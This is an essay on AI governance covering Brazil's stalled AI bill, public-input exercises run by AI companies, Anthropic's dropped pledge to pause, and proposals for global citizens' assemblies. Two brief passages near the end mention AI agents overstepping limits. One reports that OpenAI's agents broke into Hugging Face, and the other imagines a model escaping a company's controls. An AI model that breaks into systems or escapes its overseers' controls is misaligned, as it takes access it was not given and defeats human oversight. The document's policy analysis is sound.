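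Copyright is probably one of the obstacles, but it is hard to say how large. In *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), the law firm TozziniFreire blames political deadlock, the election calendar and disagreement over "sensitive provisions", which it does not name. The final fight over copyright in the Senate delayed the bill by only days.

The general election in October 2026 is the best explanation for the later part of the delay. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had postponed the vote until after the election. But the election was still a year away when the main hearings ended, so it cannot explain why Ribeiro missed his original target of late 2025.

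Relations between institutions also caused some delay. The Senate had replaced the Chamber's bill with its own, and the Chamber then wanted to make its own changes to the Senate's version. Any change by the Chamber sends the bill back to the Senate, so Ribeiro wanted senators to agree to his text first. In December 2025 the government also sent Congress a separate bill to set up the supervisory network, because the constitution lets only the president propose new duties for federal agencies. These divisions are awkward for the theory of domestic ownership, which treats a country's political groups as a single owner.

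### A bill that moved faster

A second technology bill, which would let Brazil's competition authority place special duties on the largest digital platforms, offers a comparison on foreign pressure. According to iG (2026), the Finance Ministry based the bill on European and British laws, and the government says it considered about 300 contributions from 72 participants. This was a small consultation on a bill with obvious foreign influence.

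It also faced far more open opposition from the United States. In July 2026 the US government announced a 25% tariff on some Brazilian goods after an inquiry that covered digital trade. The announcement did not mention the platform bill, but a week later 20 Republican members of Congress asked the US trade representative to raise it in trade talks (The Rio Times' *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (2026)).

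The Chamber passed the platform bill on 3 December 2026, by 311 votes to 160, less than 15 months after receiving it, even though that bill was the main target of US pressure. The pressure may also have made deputies more nervous about AI rules, but it is hard to see why it would stop the AI bill and not the platform bill. Foreign origins do not explain the difference either, since the platform bill borrowed from abroad at least as openly.

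The platform bill had advantages that the AI bill lacked. The government sponsored it, and deputies voted to let it skip the committee stage. Its rapporteur, Aliel Machado, published a text and rewrote it three times to win votes. He also weakened it. According to a lawyer quoted in O Liberal's *Câmara rejeita destaques e conclui votação de PL dos mercados digitais*, a platform originally had to meet four criteria besides revenue before the authority could designate it, and now has to meet all six. The bill still needs the Senate's approval, so it is too early to call it a lasting rule. But a determined sponsor seems to have mattered more than wide consultation or local design in getting a bill through the Chamber.

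Brazilian regulators have meanwhile made their own AI rules. TozziniFreire describes a resolution that the Federal Council of Medicine adopted in February 2026, which leaves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to doctors and forbids AI systems to give patients a diagnosis directly. It was to take effect that August. Rules like this can fill gaps in particular industries, but none that TozziniFreire lists deals with the development of frontier models.

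On 11 November, Ribeiro said lawmakers still had no settled models to follow and that ordinary legislation could not keep up with the technology, according to Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026). Europe's decision to postpone its rules for high-risk AI can only have strengthened that argument for waiting. A new Congress takes office in February 2027. The AI bill will not lapse, because it came from the Senate, but the new deputies may want to change it. Under the Senate's text, most of the duties would begin two years after the law is published, so in 2029 at the earliest if Congress finishes work on the bill in 2027.

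## Public input to frontier AI companies and proposals for a global assembly

While legislatures such as Brazil's debate AI laws, companies that build frontier models write their own rules for how the models behave. Several have asked the public for input, usually on what a chatbot should say or what an AI agent may do without permission. In 2026, campaigners proposed asking the public broader questions, including how fast companies should develop frontier AI.

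### What the companies asked

| Exercise | Participants | Question | Documented change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | What rules should an AI chatbot follow? | One principle added for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | 10 teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | How could the public give its views on AI? | None reported |
| OpenAI survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which of four answers to a prompt is best? | Some edits promised to its written rules |
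| Stanford forum with six companies, 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | How should people use AI agents, and with what safeguards? | None reported |

#### Anthropic

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (*Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The sample matched US adults by age, gender, income and region, but left out people unfamiliar with generative AI (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

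Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and anything offensive, irrelevant or unclear, which left 275 statements.

To find statements with broad support, the researchers divided participants into two groups with different opinions, estimated how likely each group was to agree with each statement, and multiplied the two probabilities to get a score. A statement supported by 86% of each group would score 0.74, while one with 98% support in one group and 60% in the other would score 0.59. The cut-off was about 0.72, which gave the public constitution 95 separate ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

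Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. It tended to respond to contentious subjects by reframing them positively instead of refusing to answer. But the researchers couldn't directly measure how closely a model followed its principles, so the scores don't show that it behaved as the participants wanted.

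The model was an experiment, but Anthropic used one result of the research in a product. Its model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, lists a principle on respecting disability rights that came from the research.

Anthropic has not repeated the exercise for its later constitutions. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who studies citizens' assemblies, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote the January 2026 constitution with advice from Claude and a few outside experts. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, but the questions were about how they used AI and what they hoped for from it, so this was closer to market research than to rule-making.

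#### OpenAI

OpenAI's 2023 grants paid outside teams to build prototypes for collecting public views. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which participants ranked possible answers to difficult prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The rankings differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

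The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it appears. Participants never reviewed the Spec itself, and the model that interpreted it was one OpenAI had already trained on data about human preferences. The model's answers may therefore have matched people's views partly because it had learned to predict what they like.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes drawn from the survey, postponed others and rejected the rest. It promised to put the adopted changes in the next version of the Spec, but did not first ask participants whether the wording matched what they had meant.

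#### Meta and the Stanford forums

Meta has worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab since 2022, when nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality. A later forum on generative AI had 1,545 participants, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*.

In November 2025, Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta for a forum on AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as booking a trip. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the partners. The forum was a deliberative poll, like Taiwan's assembly, and outside groups and academics checked the briefing materials for balance, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*.

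Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if agents had to protect privacy and get the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* also reports that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Meta does not name any product it changed as a result. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the findings underscored the importance of work the company was already doing.

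### Who chooses the questions

In each exercise, the company or its partners chose the subject, and the company decided what to do with the answers. Anthropic's researchers wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, taking seven directly from principles in the company's constitution. They removed a suggestion that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to do so. Removing it was reasonable for a training experiment, but a public body might have asked whether a company should build that ability.

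OpenAI chose all the prompts and said it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules. At Stanford, the companies asked how people should use agents, although participants might also have had views on whether companies should release agents yet.

In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) objects that small groups in AI companies often set the rules for their models behind closed doors. Siu helps run the Stanford forums, which let more people into the discussion. The forums still leave those small groups in charge, so by Arnstein's standard they are only consultation.

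The companies and their partners have a reasonable case for these exercises. As Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges, a few developers already decide which values their models follow, so even limited public input may be an improvement. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that written principles give the public a direct way to influence a model. A law would take much longer to have the same effect, and companies are already releasing AI agents.

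There are also good reasons not to make every answer binding. OpenAI points out that participants judged individual responses without having to consider wider effects. Someone might see no harm in a chatbot writing a political message tailored to one voter, but object to a campaign sending millions of such messages.

Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, expects public involvement to reduce anxiety about AI and increase its use. This is an openly commercial reason for consulting people, from an author who works at IBM, and the expectation is largely untested. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five American polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Few of those people can have heard of the public input exercises, so the polls don't show that the exercises failed.

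### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic did not use a public process for its rules on when to stop development. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the company promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

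The argument for this condition is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival overtake it. But a company without a clear lead is also under the most pressure to cut corners, so the new policy releases Anthropic from pausing when a pause would hurt it most.

Anthropic removed its promise to pause after 29 months and did not need anyone else's consent, whereas Colorado's leaders needed a legislative vote to weaken their law.

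Public participation might not have kept Anthropic from changing its pledge, since a company can ignore an assembly as easily as its own promise. No one outside Anthropic had the power to enforce the pledge or block a change to it. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish changes to their safety plans and give reasons for them, which lets outsiders object to the changes but does not let them block them.

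A company can also strengthen its own rules quickly. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic promised independent evaluators the kind of access to its systems that employees have, and OpenAI made the same promise within hours. Unless a law or contract makes these promises binding, either company can withdraw them just as quickly.

### Landemore's plans for a world assembly

Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had already called for randomly chosen citizens to help govern AI. In August 2026 Landemore set out a plan with three stages:

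- AI models question a very large number of people and write a first draft of a "global constitution" for AI within months.
- People in different countries discuss and correct the draft online, with AI systems moderating.
- National and local assemblies, ideally with referendums, feed into a final world assembly, which can approve, change or replace the text.

The first stage would rely on AI companies because their products already reach about a billion people a month. Landemore admits that this would limit the draft's legitimacy, because the participants might not represent humanity and the models summarising their views reflect particular values. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with surveys of people in 88 countries. Some of the models gave more secular or individualist answers than any of the societies surveyed.

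Seven weeks later, Landemore published a second essay with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. They wrote it in response to a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for slower progress in AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei, but Landemore and Tang argue that even agreement between the companies will not stop the race.

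They compare the race to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can leave to catch a hare alone. They would all prefer a share of the stag, and a hunter leaves only for fear that someone else will. The stag represents a safe, shared slowdown, and the hare represents a temporary lead for one company or country.

Invented numbers make the logic clearer. The table shows how much a government values each outcome.

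| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

Slowing down is better on average only if the government is more than 75% sure that its rival will do the same. With several rivals, each has to be very reliable. If each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

Landemore and Tang think the solution is assurance, which requires a way to verify what others are doing and a witness everyone believes. They do not think evaluators engaged by the companies could be that witness, especially if they judge a model against danger thresholds the companies wrote. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) says nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but there is no common benchmark.

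An assembly of ordinary people would be independent, but it would have to rely on experts to inspect data centres and detect cheating. It might be most useful for deciding what inspectors should look for and whether their findings justify slowing down.

The comparison with a stag hunt also depends on how much governments value being ahead. If a government values a lead at 5 instead of 3 when its rival slows down, it does better by racing whatever the rival does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and a trusted witness no longer solves the problem. Hendrix quotes President Trump's comment that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests that Trump sees the race this way. In a prisoner's dilemma, an assembly would have to change what leaders want, which is much harder than reassuring them about their rivals.

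### Members, money and time

A 100-member assembly that matched the world's population would have about 17 members each from China and India and four from the United States. That would be fair to individuals, but Americans might reject its decisions about their leading companies because they had so few seats. Members from authoritarian countries might also be afraid to disagree with their governments, even if they were chosen by a fair lottery.

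A global assembly would probably cost little compared with training frontier models. France's climate convention had a budget of more than €5 million for 150 members, and a world assembly would also need interpreters and either long-distance travel or reliable internet access. The source of the money matters more, because a company that pays for an assembly on slowing its own work has a conflict of interest. Landemore wants technology companies to provide resources for the early stages and governments to fund the assemblies, with the United Nations (UN) convening the last one so that the companies do not end up owning the process.

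The timetable is a greater problem, because Landemore expects the first draft within months, but the human deliberation that would give it more legitimacy would take several years.

### The citizens' track at the UN

Citizens' Track on AI is a separate campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international talks on AI. Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Connected by Data, a campaign group, is its interim secretariat.

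The campaign's main target is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) explains that a UN panel of 40 researchers assesses the evidence, which the Dialogue is meant to turn into direction for policymakers. At the end of July, the campaign published recommendations for including citizens in the next meeting, due in New York in 2027. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. The assemblies could take place without the UN's permission, but the UN would have to agree to include their conclusions in the talks.

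Internazionale's *Come governare le ia* (2026) points out that the Dialogue consults experts and ordinary people but is not yet an assembly in which people take part directly. It also describes a 2021 world assembly of 100 ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who wrote a declaration on a sustainable future and presented it at a UN climate conference. The declaration had no effect, and Internazionale blames politicians for this. That may be fair, but an AI assembly would have to persuade the same kind of politicians.

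Another permanent assembly was being set up in 2025, with an initial focus on climate. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, hope that such an institution could educate millions of people about AI governance. Public awareness would matter a great deal because a world assembly of 100 people would include about one person in 80 million. Ireland's assembly included a much larger share of the population, and many voters were still unaware of it.

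### Whether an assembly could keep up

Critics say AI changes faster than assemblies can meet, and the summer of 2026 is a good example. Days after the Geneva meeting, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By mid-September, the heads of two leading companies were calling for a slower pace. The Dialogue will not meet again until 2027, and an assembly that began work in July would have had to revise its briefing papers almost immediately. Companies are also beginning to use AI to help build its successors, which could leave assemblies even less time.

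Assemblies can produce results quickly. Taiwan had its fraud law about four months after its assembly met, though officials were already writing the law. No government is drafting a treaty on the pace of frontier AI, so an assembly on that subject would have no draft to speed up.

A standing assembly would not have to recruit and train new members for every question. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes an American council of 100 people with two-year terms. Members would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three constitutions for AI models from a pool of existing ones. The council could respond faster than a new assembly, but companies could more easily identify and lobby its members.

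Those members would also have less control than the word "council" suggests, because experts in government and industry would prepare their training and frontier AI companies would supply some of the constitutions. Companies could steer the choice by offering only constitutions they already liked, as village leaders in Indonesia seem to have influenced the women's shortlist.

Another reply, suggested in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, is that citizens could agree before a crisis how far officials may go, leave the emergency itself to them, and review afterwards whether they acted legitimately. For example, an assembly might decide that if a model escapes a company's controls, the company must stop testing it until independent experts have found the cause. Officials could apply that rule the same day without reconvening the assembly.

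A law could also fix the principle while experts update the numbers. The EU's AI Act does something similar by letting the Commission change the amount of computing power that puts a model under the strictest duties. This approach would deal with much of the speed problem. But a technical change can defeat the principle. Raising the threshold tenfold, for example, might exempt most of the models that worried the assembly. Citizens would therefore need the power to review important changes, and the experts would need to explain their reasons in language the members could follow.

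Under this arrangement, Anthropic could have revised its tests for dangerous capabilities as it learned more, but would have needed outside agreement to remove its promise to pause.

The pace of AI development is an unusual subject for an assembly because a decision to slow it could allow more time for later decisions. The first decision would still have to come before any slowdown, so the objection that assemblies are too slow applies most strongly to the first meeting.

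### Whether the subject is too technical

Few people know how to test whether a model can help design a weapon, and an assembly could not learn how in a few weekends. Like the technical decisions in Pakistan's village projects, such tests are probably best left to experts.

People don't need that knowledge to decide how much risk is acceptable or who should bear it, and experts have no special authority on those questions. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's first AI law, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The law covered decisions about jobs and loans, which are closer to everyday experience than frontier models are, so the discussion is only a partial test of public deliberation about frontier AI.

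The two kinds of question are hard to separate in practice. Whether to slow down depends partly on how dangerous the next models will be and whether a pause would make them safer, and experts disagree about both. An assembly would have to hear that disagreement. If its organisers chose experts from only one side, they could largely determine the result.

### Whether any government would listen

Amodei's call for a slower pace was poorly received in Washington and Beijing. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, while David Sacks, a White House adviser, said companies were free to slow down on their own. China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition". A world assembly would be asking these governments to accept a request from members of the public that they had just refused from industry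 leaders.

Landemore does not claim that the result would be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which campaigners and governments have used for decades to put pressure on others. However, governments adopted that declaration through the UN in 1948, and they might not adopt an assembly's text. Even if they did, influence that grows over decades would come too late for people who think the danger is a few years away.

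She also expects countries that refuse to take part to lose access to joint research and to favourable deals on chips and computing power. This might influence a small country, but it is hard to see how it would work against the United States. The US has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Korea Times, and other countries need its chips and data centres much more than it needs theirs.

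The assembly would also need supporters after its members went home. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to random selection and deliberation, and should focus instead on lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. If the local assemblies in the citizens' track kept meeting, they might become groups that press their own governments to act.

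A national or state assembly could lead to binding rules more easily than a global one. Gardels's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* explains that California's government is already asking residents about AI's effects on work and society through its Engaged California platform. The state can also regulate the frontier companies based there, as it did with SB 53, but it cannot promise them that China will slow down too.
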